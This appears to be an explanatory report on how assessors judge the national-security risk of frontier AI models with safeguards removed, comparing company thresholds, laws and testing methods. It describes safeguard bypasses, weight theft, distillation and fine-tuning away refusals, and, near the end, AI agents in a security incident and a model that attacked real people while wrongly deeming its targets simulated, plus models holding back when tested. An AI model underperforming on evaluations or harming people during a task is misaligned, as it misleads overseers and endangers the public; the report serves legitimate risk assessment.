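# Judging whether an AI model without safeguards threatens national security

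## What an unmitigated model is and why it is judged separately

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. The companies that build them test each one before release for abilities that could help someone do harm on a national scale, chiefly by breaking into computer systems or making chemical and biological weapons. Governments also run tests. According to *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, a paper from Harvard's Belfer Center, developers and the official AI institutes of Britain and the United States now treat a major AI-assisted terrorist attack as a credible concern. Testers examine both the product that customers will use and the *unmitigated model*, which is the same model assessed as if the protections against its misuse were absent or had failed.

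### One system, two questions

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Fable 5 went on general sale with strong safeguards. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to vetted organisations in Project Glasswing, a programme for people who defend critical software. Both are the same underlying system, with identical weights (the numbers that make a model work).

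A result in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the pair, its report on their tests, risks and safeguards, shows why the distinction matters. Testers gave Mythos 5 a set of known crashes in an outdated version of the Firefox browser's JavaScript engine, with some of the browser's usual defences missing, and asked it to turn one into a working exploit, meaning code that uses a flaw to take control. It succeeded in 221 of 250 attempts, or 88.4%. Claude Opus 4.8, the strongest model Anthropic had sold to everyone until then, succeeded in 8.8% of attempts.

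A Fable 5 customer who asks for the same work should get results close to the second figure, because Fable's safeguards detect the request and hand it to Opus 4.8. Anthropic inferred this from how consistently the safeguards triggered, since it left cyberattack scores for Fable out of the system card. On a different exploit test, the safeguards flagged 407 of 410 attempts, after an average of 27 turns of work. Anthropic did publish cyber results for Fable in its launch post, where Fable made no progress on the tasks, but that test used a mode that blocked flagged requests instead of handing them to Opus 4.8. Together these results support the inference fairly well, at least when nobody is trying to get around the safeguards.

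The 88.4% figure measures what the system can do, and a figure near 8.8% measures what a member of the public can get from it. Each system has only one figure of the first kind, but the second varies with the kind of user. For example, Anthropic also planned a version for selected biologists, with the biology and chemistry safeguards removed and the cyber safeguards left on. Someone who stole the weights would be another kind of user.

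### The terms

A *mitigation* is any measure that lowers the risk from a model. A *safeguard* is a mitigation that the developer trains into the model or places around it to block harmful use. A locked server room, for example, is a mitigation but not a safeguard. Companies use both terms more loosely.

A *helpful-only model* is a version that the developer has trained to follow instructions without training it to refuse harmful ones. Testers need it because when a model refuses a question about a pathogen, they can't tell whether it could have answered. For Mythos 5, Anthropic used an earlier helpful-only version in its expert trials on biological and chemical weapons, and in its automated tests on known biological weapons. Even that version considered refusing, or underperformed, on a small fraction of the tasks, but Anthropic thought the effect was too small to change its conclusions.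 Anthropic had not directly compared the helpful-only version with the finished model, though it expected their dangerous abilities to be broadly similar.

"Unmitigated" describes an assumption that an assessor makes, while a helpful-only model is real software that comes close to meeting it. Mythos 5 is further from meeting it. Anthropic's wording can be misleading. One passage in its *System Card* (2026) for the successor pair, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, describes Mythos 5.1 as having no safeguards. The document's summary calls the model's safeguards "more permissive" and adds that it refused malicious coding requests about as often as other recent Claude models did. The summary seems more accurate. When a company reports a result "without safeguards", it helps to check which ones the testers removed.

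A *jailbreak* is a way of prompting a model to get past its safeguards. Most unlock only one behaviour. A *universal jailbreak* unlocks a whole class of harmful tasks and would bring a public product closest to its unmitigated form.

*Uplift* is how much better people do at a harmful task with the model than without it. Measuring it requires human participants as well as a model. In one Anthropic trial on novel chemical agents, seven chemists with doctorates worked with Mythos 5 and three worked with only the internet, and outside experts graded their work. With groups that small, only a large difference between them would be meaningful. The method is still unsettled, and the US standards agency, NIST, is taking public comments on draft guidance for evaluating uplift until February 22, 2027.

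*Inherent risk* is the risk before mitigations are counted, and *residual risk* is what remains after them. Anthropic assessed both for Mythos 5 and known chemical and biological weapons. It could not say with full confidence whether the unmitigated model would significantly help someone with basic technical training make such a weapon, so it decided to proceed as if it would. After counting its protections, Anthropic judged the remaining risk of catastrophe to be low but not negligible. The first assessment will make the release look reckless to anyone who doesn't read the second, which on its own may not show how much the low risk depends on the protections.

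### The kinds of mitigation

Developers have six main kinds to draw on.

- Removal of training data: the developer leaves dangerous material out of what the model learns from.
- Trained refusal: the developer trains the model to decline harmful requests.
- Classifiers: separate AI systems check requests and answers, and block the ones that look harmful or pass them to a weaker model.
- Access limits: the developer decides who may use which version, as Anthropic does with Mythos 5 and OpenAI with a programme called Trusted Access for Cyber.
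- Monitoring: the developer keeps records of use and searches them for misuse, which is why Anthropic requires 30 days' retention of all traffic on models of the Mythos class.
- Weight security: the developer guards the weights against theft.

Data removal and trained refusal are safeguards that shape the model's weights, so any copy of the weights retains their effects. Classifiers, access limits and monitoring work only while the model runs on computers that the developer or its partners control, so they don't restrict a thief who copies the weights and runs the model elsewhere.

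Removing material from the training data is hard to classify as a safeguard because assessors can't switch it off for a test. They will normally treat what the model never learned as a limit on its capabilities, unless an attacker could plausibly obtain the weights and train the missing material back in.

### Why the unmitigated case matters

One reason to judge the unmitigated model, even though almost no customer will use it, is that a developer cannot tell how much protection is enough until it knows what the protection has to contain. Anthropic worked in that order. When it first previewed models of this class, it said that wider access would depend on whether it could build sufficient safeguards, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026).

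Safeguards also fail. In spring 2026 the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, covertly tested four of the most widely used chatbots and reported the results in *Covert Testing Used Common Platforms to Create Viable Attack Plans* (2026). The safeguards on all four reacted at some point, but all four chatbots still gave information that could help someone plan an attack. The plans were for conventional attacks and the tests came before Fable 5, so they do not measure the heavier safeguards that followed. But they show that determined people without a laboratory can get past the protections on a mass-market product. The US government later brought about a suspension of Fable 5 over a reported bypass. When the suspension ended, Anthropic wrote in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it is probably impossible to make any model fully jailbreak-proof.

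Theft is the second route. Anthropic wrote that a highly sophisticated, well-resourced state that made a determined attempt could have "a significant chance" of reaching Mythos 5's biological abilities without safeguards, for instance by stealing the weights. It added that it did not think such states were making this a priority. However, a state's intentions can change faster than a company can rebuild its security.

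Other developers publish their weights on purpose. Anyone can download and alter these *open-weight models*, and the download does not include the developer's classifiers and monitoring. The Strategist's *AI's national‑security risks are falling through the gaps* describes how researchers asked 64 experts about five national-scale AI threats to Australia, including people modifying open-weight models to remove safety measures or strengthen dangerous abilities. For these models, the unmitigated case is the actual case, because any user who wants an unmitigated version can have one.

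A closed model's abilities can also spread indirectly through distillation, in which a developer trains one model on the outputs of a stronger one. The new model gains the stronger model's abilities without its safeguards. If the developer then releases the new model openly, any malicious user can obtain it. Chris Meserole described distillation to a US House subcommittee in *The AI Security Landscape* (Meserole, 2026). He directs the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. He speaks for companies whose models are being copied, but the technical point does not depend on that.

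Finally, developers use their models before the public does, sometimes in less restricted forms. Anthropic's staff had used Mythos 5 extensively before its release. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a commentary, argues that security at the leading companies has not kept up with the models they run internally, though it does not measure this. Still, a safeguard that exists only in the public product does not stop an intruder or rogue employee who reaches the internal version.

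How much effort an assessor should put into judging the unmitigated model depends on which attacker they have in mind. Anthropic says that where it already has the mitigations needed to keep risk low, it may analyse in less detail whether a model has crossed a threshold, because less depends on the answer. That seems right for an amateur using a chatbot, since the model's exact level of ability matters little if the classifiers work. It applies much less well to a state that might take the weights, because the classifiers would no longer protect the model and only its ability would be left to assess.

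### Who makes the judgement, and in what order

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, sorts dangerous abilities into High and Critical levels, and requires safeguards for a Critical model even during development. Anthropic has a Responsible Scaling Policy. Google DeepMind defines its critical levels as those at which a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm "absent mitigation measures", which is the unmitigated standard almost word for word. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compared these policies with those of nine other companies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). It found that all twelve companies included measures to prevent misuse of a deployed model, and eleven included security for model weights.

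The White House's executive order of June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, requires several departments to build a classified process for measuring models' cyber abilities and to set the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". One of these departments acts through the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects the US government's most sensitive systems.

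The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, is the AI industry's main point of contact with the government for testing. By May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. Developers frequently give it versions with reduced or removed safeguards, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. NIST reports that CAISI also convenes a taskforce, which includes NSA experts and had members from more than ten agencies by May 2026. The centre has since taken the name used in the title of NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, but documents from the first half of 2026 use the older name.

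The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the British government's testing body, examined both questions for Anthropic's June models. It tested early versions of Mythos 5 on simulated computer networks and separately tested Fable 5's safeguards.

Assessments follow roughly the same order, whoever does them. The assessor first sets a *capability threshold*, a level of dangerous ability that triggers stronger protections or a decision. The assessor then sets up a version of the model that will show its full ability, in an environment where it can do no damage. Testers gather evidence, and the assessor compares it with the threshold and judges how much the model adds to what attackers can already do. Only then does the assessor take mitigations into account. The remaining risk is reported to the people who must decide whether to release the model, to whom, and how much to tell the public and the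 government about the findings.

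## Where the thresholds are set

Test results mean little until somebody has decided how much ability is too much. For most frontier models, the developer makes that decision in a published policy. METR compared twelve company policies in December 2025 and found capability thresholds in all but those of Naver, Cohere and NVIDIA. Most of the thresholds concern weapons and cyberattacks, but they differ in who gets the model's help, what that help lets those people do, and what those people could have done without it.

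### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

OpenAI decides which dangers to track before it sets any level. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a risk has to meet five criteria:

- Plausible: OpenAI can identify a causal path from frontier AI to severe harm.
- Measurable: OpenAI can build or adopt tests that closely track the potential for that harm.
- Severe: the harm could mean death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.
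- Net new: nobody could bring about the same outcome, at that scale or cost, with the tools of about 2021 and no frontier AI.
- Instantaneous or irremediable: people feel the harm at once, or nobody has a feasible way to remedy it.

OpenAI tracks three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI that speeds up AI research. It moved nuclear and radiological weapons to a list for further research, on the grounds that nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting. A grave danger can therefore drop off the main list because a company can't measure it. This leaves a gap for national security assessors that probably only a government can fill.

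Each tracked area has two levels. A model is High if it significantly increases the risk of severe harm through an existing route. It is Critical if it brings a meaningful risk of a new kind of threat "with no ready precedent". In biology and chemistry, High means that the model gives a novice (anyone with a basic relevant technical background) meaningful help in creating a known threat. Critical means that the model either enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat or, once connected to the right equipment, can complete the whole engineering or synthesis cycle for a biological threat with no human involved.

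In cybersecurity, a model reaches High by automating whole operations against "reasonably hardened" targets (a hardened system is one whose owners have strengthened its defences), or by automating the discovery and exploitation of flaws that matter in real operations. There are two routes to Critical:

- The exploit route: the model, equipped with tools, finds *zero-days*, which are software flaws unknown to those who could fix them. With no person stepping in, it turns flaws of every severity into working exploits for "many hardened real-world critical systems".
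- The attack route: given only a high-level goal, the model devises and carries out "end-to-end novel strategies for cyberattacks against hardened targets".

A model could qualify by meeting either condition without the other. A model that finds flaws everywhere would qualify by the exploit route even if it couldn't navigate a large network. The attack route doesn't require zero-days, so a model would also qualify if it got into a well-defended organisation by combining known weaknesses in an original way.

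OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) promised a revision, and Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) described the rewriting as under way. OpenAI placed its Astra model at Critical on September 1, before updating the framework, and the two conditions it gave in *Path to Astra* (2026) were still those of 2025.

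### Anthropic's two levels for weapons

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has separate thresholds for non-novel and novel chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses the first threshold if it can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and deploy non-novel weapons with "serious potential for catastrophic damages".

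A model reaches the novel level if it can "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that is now the main barrier to developing new weapons of this kind. Anthropic describes a well-resourced team that uses the model for the whole job, from design to dissemination. Without the model, the team would have to recruit one of a small number of world-leading specialists.

Footnotes define several of these phrases. The "small number" is in the hundreds. A well-resourced team might have millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top programmes. "Without the model" means a world with only the best AI models of 2023. The weapons are those that could cause events comparable to COVID-19 or worse. This is more precise than most company thresholds, but an evaluator must still judge whether software can replace a specialist whom hardly any test team could hire for comparison.

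Anthropic revised the level to its current wording on May 26, 2026, "to better track the threat model of concern", according to its version history (Anthropic, 2026). In the policy that METR compared in December 2025, the higher level concerned substantial uplift to moderately resourced state programmes. The threshold now refers to a missing expert instead of a state programme, so it fits a rich private group as well as a government. The 2025 levels also covered radiological and nuclear weapons, which the current ones omit. Version 3.4, in force since July, was still the latest when Anthropic (2026) updated the version list on December 2, 2026.

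The policy has no threshold for cyberattacks. Its other two levels concern misaligned AI in high-stakes settings and the automation of research. The omission is surprising, given that Anthropic restricts its own model, Mythos 5, because of its cyber abilities. Those restrictions provide some protection, but outsiders have no published standard to hold the company to.

Crossing a threshold also has different consequences at the two companies. OpenAI's framework calls for halting further development at Critical until OpenAI has specified safeguards and security controls to a Critical standard. Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026 and now separates what it plans to do itself from what it recommends for the whole industry. It says it cannot commit to following the industry recommendations on its own, because if one careful developer paused, those with the weakest protections would set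 the pace of development.

### Google DeepMind, and how the wordings compare

Google DeepMind identifies the main foreseeable paths by which a model could cause severe harm, then defines each critical capability level as the smallest set of abilities a model would need to cause harm that way. In version 3.0 of its framework, which METR included in a December 2025 comparison, a model reaches the level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons when it gives "low to medium resourced actors" enough uplift to increase expected harm at a severe scale. The cyber level is defined similarly, by uplift in high-impact cyberattacks.

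The weapons thresholds compare as follows.

| Threshold | Who gets help | What the help makes possible | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Novices with a basic technical background | Known biological or chemical threats | Tools available in 2021 |
| OpenAI, Critical | Experts, or nobody (the model works alone) | A highly dangerous novel threat, or a full production cycle | None stated |
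| Anthropic, non-novel | People with basic technical backgrounds | Weapons with serious potential for catastrophe | None stated |
| Anthropic, novel | A well-resourced team | Novel weapons, from design to dissemination | The best AI models of 2023 |
| Google DeepMind, uplift level 1 | Low to medium resourced actors | Added expected harm at severe scale | No generative AI |

A fixed baseline keeps the threshold from rising with each new model. If developers compared each model only with its predecessor, many small improvements could produce a very dangerous model without any model crossing the threshold. The drawback is that a model can cross the threshold while giving attackers nothing they couldn't get from a rival's product.

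Companies also define the same labels differently, so a headline that a model has "reached Critical" could describe quite different abilities. Under Microsoft's levels, as reproduced by METR, a model is Critical if it significantly lowers the barriers for a low-skilled person to develop and deliver a known weapon. OpenAI classes help for novices with known threats as High, and its Critical level starts with novel threats or full automation.

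Microsoft's Low level has a more serious problem because it includes a model that "does not respond to queries" about such attacks. Under a literal reading, a highly capable model would count as Low if its developer had trained it to refuse. Microsoft also commits to drawing out a model's full capabilities in testing, which should prevent that result, but the definition alone does not distinguish inability from refusal.

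### How the law treats safeguards in a definition

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023 and President Trump revoked in January 2025, defined a "dual-use foundation model" as a large, broadly applicable model that performed very well at tasks posing a serious risk to security, or that someone could easily modify to do so. One example was a model that substantially lowered the barrier for non-experts to make weapons of mass destruction. Models met the definition "even if they are provided to end users with technical safeguards" meant to keep users from the unsafe capabilities.

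Because of that clause, a developer could not argue that good safeguards put its model outside the definition. The words about easy modification covered cases where someone might train the safeguards away. The order had no test for "high levels of performance". Until the Commerce Department could write technical conditions, the reporting duty applied to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. That figure measures the size of the training effort and is only a rough guide to danger. The US government's current threshold, for covered frontier models, is classified.

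California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, takes another approach. Its central term, "catastrophic risk", means a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work with a frontier model will materially contribute to a single very harmful incident. The incident must kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. It must also involve one of the following:

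- expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- a cyberattack, or a crime such as murder or theft, that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight
- a model that evades the control of its developer or user.

Because of the oversight requirement, the cyberattack clause would seem not to cover a hacker who closely directed a model through an attack on a power grid, though this is one of the misuse cases that national security assessors worry about most.

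The natural reading of SB 53 is that a developer should first assess what a model can do, then consider mitigations. The law requires large developers to describe thresholds for judging whether a model "has capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk", in a clause that METR reproduces. It also covers "storage" of a model as well as its use, and stolen weights come without the classifiers. However, the definition of catastrophic risk doesn't mention safeguards, so a developer could argue that strong ones make a risk immaterial, and therefore not catastrophic under the statute.

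California legislators also excluded risks from information that anyone can find in a substantially similar form from a source other than an AI model of this kind.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The version legislators first passed used the term "critical harm" and set the threshold at 100 people killed or seriously injured. They later amended it to closely follow California's definition of catastrophic risk.

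The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can sign to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, lets them set their own thresholds. For each systemic risk, they must define measurable tiers in terms of model capabilities, and may add estimates of risk or of how the model tends to behave. At least one tier must be higher than any the model has reached.

Under that last condition, OpenAI would apparently need to write a new tier if one of its models reached Critical. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, its compliance document for California and EU law, has three tiers for cyberattack capability, and the top one repeats the two Critical conditions almost word for word. OpenAI first compares the model with the tiers, and then considers safeguards when it decides whether the residual risk is acceptable.

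### Capability, risk and harm

These definitions rest on different things. OpenAI's levels describe capability, Google DeepMind's bring in estimated risk, and California's figures describe harm.

A capability threshold is useful because evaluators can test for it before release. The result doesn't depend on how many terrorists are looking for help or whether the developer adds a classifier, so this kind of threshold is the natural choice for a model without safeguards. But it doesn't establish how much danger the capability creates or why the threshold shouldn't be lower.

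A risk threshold states how much danger is acceptable, usually by combining the probability of a harm with its severity. In the simplest form:

added expected harm = (probability of an attack with the model − probability without it) × harm if it happens

Suppose a model raised the yearly chance of an attack that kills 10,000 people from 1 in 1,000 to 2 in 1,000. That would add ten expected deaths a year. A rise to 11 in 1,000 would add a hundred. These figures are invented, but an assessor with real ones would struggle to tell the two cases apart, because attacks on that scale are too rare to leave a useful record.

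Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung compared these approaches in *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2024). They found risk thresholds more principled but harder to evaluate reliably. They recommended defining acceptable risk first, using it to help set capability thresholds, and then relying mainly on the capability thresholds for decisions. They also thought regulators had the most legitimacy to decide how much risk is acceptable, and that risk thresholds should carry more weight if risk estimates improve.

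Google DeepMind's wording, "expected harm at severe scale", describes risk, so an evaluator has to make assumptions about attackers before deciding whether a *capability* level applies. This ties the threshold more closely to what people care about, but it also gives honest evaluators more room to disagree.

A threshold based on harm is easy to understand, and a court can establish whether fifty people were killed or badly hurt. It works well for deciding which incidents a company must report or answer for, but it triggers precautions too late. SB 53 avoids this problem by covering the *risk* of such harm, though it doesn't specify how probable the harm has to be.

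OpenAI's two documents suggest that, in practice, its capability levels are only loosely tied to the severity of harm. The *Preparedness Framework* defines severe harm as thousands of casualties or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The compliance document includes risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses. The money figures differ more than a hundredfold, yet the top cyber level is nearly identical in both. This may be reasonable, since a model that could break into many hardened systems could plausibly cause harm on either scale. But if OpenAI had derived its capability levels from an acceptable level of risk, as Koessler and colleagues recommend, such a large difference in harm would probably have changed at least one of them. OpenAI states how severe the harm must be but does not give a maximum acceptable probability.

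### Making one clause measurable

To reach Critical by the exploit route, a model must work without human intervention and produce "functional zero-day exploits of all severity levels". It must also do this against "many hardened real-world critical systems". Before testing can begin, an evaluator has to decide what nearly every word of that criterion means.

- *Functional*: an exploit may work nearly every time or once in a hundred tries. The evaluator has to fix a success rate and the number of attempts allowed.
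- *Zero-day*: the flaw must be unknown, so a test built on published flaws can only be a proxy. For Astra, OpenAI was concerned that the model might have seen an existing test's answers in training, and built a new set of 20 recently disclosed flaws. That made memorisation less likely, but people already knew about those flaws. The stronger evidence was that the model also found and used two unknown ones during the test.
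- *All severity levels*: taken literally, this includes trivial flaws. OpenAI presumably means that the model's reach extends to the most serious ones.
- *Many*: the evaluator needs a number, and a rule for counting. Five browsers built on the same engine might be five systems or one.
- *Hardened*: somebody has to list which defences are switched on and how up to date the software is. Anthropic's Firefox test used an outdated version with some defences missing, so it is weak evidence on this point.
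- *Real-world critical*: billions of people depend on web browsers, but "critical systems" may also suggest power stations and hospitals. OpenAI mentions military and industrial systems when it describes the associated danger.
- *Without human intervention*: people choose the target, set up the test and may restart a run that stalls. The evaluator has to decide which of these count as intervention.

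A measurable threshold might require a model to produce working exploits for at least five of ten named, fully updated systems, within a fixed budget and with no human input after the start. Anyone could check a result against that threshold, but whoever chose the systems, the number required and the budget would largely determine whether a model met it.

OpenAI hasn't published a version like this. The expert-led evidence it described for Astra covered two demanding and important targets, a hardened browser and a hardened operating system, but two is a small number to call "many". OpenAI also wrote in its summary that the model could work "without a person guiding each step", which is easier to satisfy than working without human intervention. The judgement may well be right, but a reader can't reach it from the wording of the threshold and the published results alone.

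The alternative is to use fixed test scores as thresholds. METR notes that xAI and Magic rely on these more than most other developers. Scores are easy to check, but they quickly become outdated. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a public test of writing exploits for known flaws, so the test can't show whether a later model is more dangerous.

### The objection that companies write their own limits

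Critics complain that the thresholds are vague and object to who sets them. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* calls the 2025 version clearly better than the original but "underspecified". One of its complaints is that the sections on safeguards generally don't state how sure OpenAI must be that the safeguards work, which makes the framework less of a commitment. Even a precisely defined threshold would achieve little if the response it required were vague.

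In a commentary on Astra, the Michael Dukakis Institute pointed out that Critical is a threshold on OpenAI's own scale and that OpenAI does the assessing. The institute credited the company with disclosing facts against its own interest, but it wanted an outside registry of which systems have crossed significant thresholds. Microsoft's Critical threshold differs from OpenAI's, which supports that request.

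Anthropic's revisions to its thresholds give the critics some further support, because a company that can reword a threshold as its models approach it never has to cross it. Anthropic changed its threshold for automated research in April 2026 and again in July, and its novel-weapons threshold in May. But both companies have also acted as if their thresholds matter. Anthropic publishes marked-up copies of most changes, and OpenAI applied its highest level to its own model and delayed parts of that model's development and release.

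Anthropic largely concedes that the thresholds are vague. When it introduced its rewritten policy in February 2026, it said that preset capability levels had turned out "far more ambiguous than we anticipated" (Anthropic, 2026). In biology, for example, its models passed most of the quick tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests weren't enough to show that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were still ambiguous, partly because stronger models were available by the time such studies finished. It therefore applied the stricter safeguards whenever it couldn't tell whether a model had crossed a threshold.

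Developers also argue that precise thresholds would be premature. Microsoft defends qualitative thresholds as more flexible while understanding of the risks is still developing. An early version of Anthropic's policy called for a sixfold safety buffer between the company's models and a threshold, but Anthropic dropped the figure in October 2024 because it couldn't confidently predict such a buffer with its methods.

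That is a fair reason to write thresholds in words, but a weaker reason to leave those words unexplained after a company has applied them, because OpenAI could say what it counted as "many" without any advance in the science of testing.

Anthropic doesn't really dispute the objection to developers setting their own thresholds. Its policy says it would probably be best for third parties to decide which developers must make a case for safety and whether that case is good enough. For now, California's law and the EU code both require developers to write their own thresholds.

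## Preparing and containing the model for testing

A threshold describes an ability, but testers only see what one version of a model does under particular conditions. A dangerous model can look safe if that version refuses to help, has too little time, or has the wrong tools. If testers remove these limits and then fail to contain the model, the test can cause damage, as happened several times in 2026.

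### Which version to test

A developer assessing a model usually has several versions of it or can make them. Some require *fine-tuning*, which means training a finished model further on narrower material.

| Version | What testers learn from it | What they can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Released product | What an ordinary customer can get | Abilities behind refusals and filters |
| Product with its filters off | What a user can get if the classifiers fail | Abilities behind trained refusals |
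| Helpful-only version | What the model can do when it doesn't refuse | What further training could add |
| Version fine-tuned for the dangerous task | Roughly the most that an attacker with the weights could get | Gains from better data or a bigger budget |

Which version of the model to test depends on the attacker. A helpful-only version gives a reasonable estimate of what a customer with a good jailbreak could do. Someone who has stolen the weights, or downloaded them after the developer published them, can also retrain the model, so testers need a fine-tuned version to estimate what that person could do. Testers also need to test the released product, mainly to find out whether its safeguards work.

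Some versions described as less restricted are also more capable. *Closing the AI Security Gap* reports that OpenAI gave vetted defenders a version of GPT-5.4 fine-tuned for greater cyber ability as well as fewer restrictions. Testers who only removed the refusals from the ordinary GPT-5.4 would probably have underestimated the capabilities of the version some customers already had. With the equivalent version of GPT-5.5, OpenAI mainly loosened the restrictions. The commentary also warns that companies may never evaluate the variants they keep in-house.

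### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

Developers of open-weight models used to estimate the danger mainly by reporting how often the released version refused harmful requests. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) objected in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that a determined attacker would retrain the model. They worked at OpenAI and tried to produce the worst case themselves, using gpt-oss-120b, the larger of two open-weight models the company was preparing to release.

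The researchers imagined an attacker with technical expertise, good training data and millions of dollars to spend on computing, but without the means to build a comparable model from scratch. They first made a helpful-only version of the model, which refused almost no unsafe requests and kept its general abilities. They then trained one version for biology, with web browsing, and another for hacking, using 264 practice challenges from security competitions and similar sources.

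The released model's refusals had hidden much of its ability in biology. It scored about zero on a set of long-form questions about biological threats because it declined to answer. The fine-tuned version scored above the expert baseline of roughly 20%, but still fell short of human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols.

The main comparison was with o3, a model OpenAI had placed below its High level. The biology version beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's own tests and did worse on the others. On outside tests from SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, it performed about as well as o3 on average. It also scored about 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek R1, a Chinese open-weight model, with browsing.

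The hacking version barely improved on the original model, which had never refused these tests and so had no refusals to remove. Its gain on professional-level challenges was within the margin of error. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as managing time badly, using tools clumsily and giving up too soon.

According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the work and concluded that gpt-oss-120b did not reach High in either area even after this fine-tuning. The conclusion was reasonable for the attacker in the study, but less certain for a state with more money and better data. Wallace and colleagues acknowledged that their training material included no real zero-days and that their tools were fairly simple. They also hadn't fine-tuned the rival open-weight models, so they underestimated what attackers could already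 do with those.

The scores are now out of date because OpenAI has placed a later model, Astra, at Critical. The method is still useful for any model whose weights might leave the developer's control.

### When the mitigation is in the weights

In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot published a comparison of its open-weight model K3.1 Pro with a version trained without one of its protections. Wallace and colleagues had instead trained a protection away. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company removed cyberattack material from the released model's training. On Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws, the released model solved 81% of tasks, compared with 90.5% for the version trained without the cuts.

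Either version could count as the unmitigated model, because switching off filters doesn't undo this kind of mitigation. Since anyone can download and alter K3.1 Pro, testers most need to know how much of the lost ability an attacker could restore. A skilled group could gather hacking material and train K3.1 Pro on it. The 90.5% figure is a rough guide to the result, which could be higher if the group found better material than Moonshot removed. Testers could find out by fine-tuning the released model, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, and recording how much ability returned and at what cost.

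The gpt-oss study is of limited help in predicting the answer. OpenAI had cut several biology datasets by about half before training gpt-oss, yet the model did about as well in biology as o4-mini, which had no such cut. Wallace and colleagues concluded that the filtering hadn't brought easy gains in safety, and suggested that attackers might not quickly gain much by restoring the material. But they didn't test this, and halving some biology data differs from removing cyberattack material.

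Moonshot's cuts had a clearer effect, doubling the share of tasks the model failed from 9.5% to 19%. They also helped the company meet its stated aim of not advancing what freely available models can do. DeepSeek's open-weight V4.1-Flash scored 85.7% on the same test, above the released K3.1 Pro (81%) but below the version without the cuts (90.5%).

Removing the openly dangerous material left most of the hacking ability intact, probably because hacking draws heavily on ordinary programming skill. The previous model, Kimi K3, had solved only 33.3% of the tasks. In the UK AI Security Institute's tests, K3.1 Pro matched Claude Mythos 5 on three new simulated networks (*Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5*, 2026).

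### How weak elicitation gives a false all-clear

*Elicitation* means getting a model to show the most it can do in a test. A model that completes a task has the ability, but one that fails may either lack the ability or have received less help from the testers than an attacker would give it. An assessor who overlooks the second possibility may place the model below a threshold and approve weaker protections than it needs.

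How much each tool helps depends on the subject. In the gpt-oss study, most of the improvement in biology came from web browsing and the removal of refusals. On the hacking challenges, the model didn't try to browse 74% of the time, and browsing helped it make progress only 4% of the time. Internet access can also inflate a score if the model looks up the answers, so Wallace and colleagues blocked sites that held solutions.

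Repeated attempts can turn a rare success into a likely one. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, then the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is:

1 − (1 − p)^k

At a 1% success rate per attempt, a hundred attempts give a 63% chance of at least one success. Real tasks vary in difficulty, so testers have to measure how success rises with more attempts instead of calculating it from the single-attempt rate. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts at each professional-level challenge to solve 75% of them. They thought this might be feasible for a well-resourced attacker searching open-source code in private, but would probably deter someone trying to stay hidden on a live system.

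Retrying works best when the attacker can recognise success. An attacker can run an exploit to see whether it works, but a novice may not be able to tell a good answer about biology from a bad one. Choosing the model's most common answer from many attempts didn't improve its results on two biology tests.

Test results also depend on how much computing the models can use and whether they can work together. OpenAI found that its July 2026 security incident, described below, was caused mainly by agents (models carrying out long tasks by themselves) that used very large amounts of reasoning. The agents also shared their discoveries, and so got much further than any one of them might have alone. Testers who ran the same agents briefly and separately could have missed much of that ability.

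In the gpt-oss study, every model scored zero on the *cyber ranges* (simulated computer networks for testing attacks) unless the testers gave it hints. These hints stand in for a skilled person guiding the model. Success with them suggests that the model could help an expert, but not that it could meet OpenAI's Critical conditions, which require it to work without that guidance.

Models may also believe, rightly or wrongly, that they are being tested. They could then hold back and appear weaker than they are, or act more recklessly. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) reran in simulation a UK test in which the model had attacked real people. The model frequently reasoned, for invalid reasons, that its targets were part of the simulation. They recommend that evaluators treat such behaviour as important evidence even when the model's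 reasoning suggests that it thinks nothing is real.

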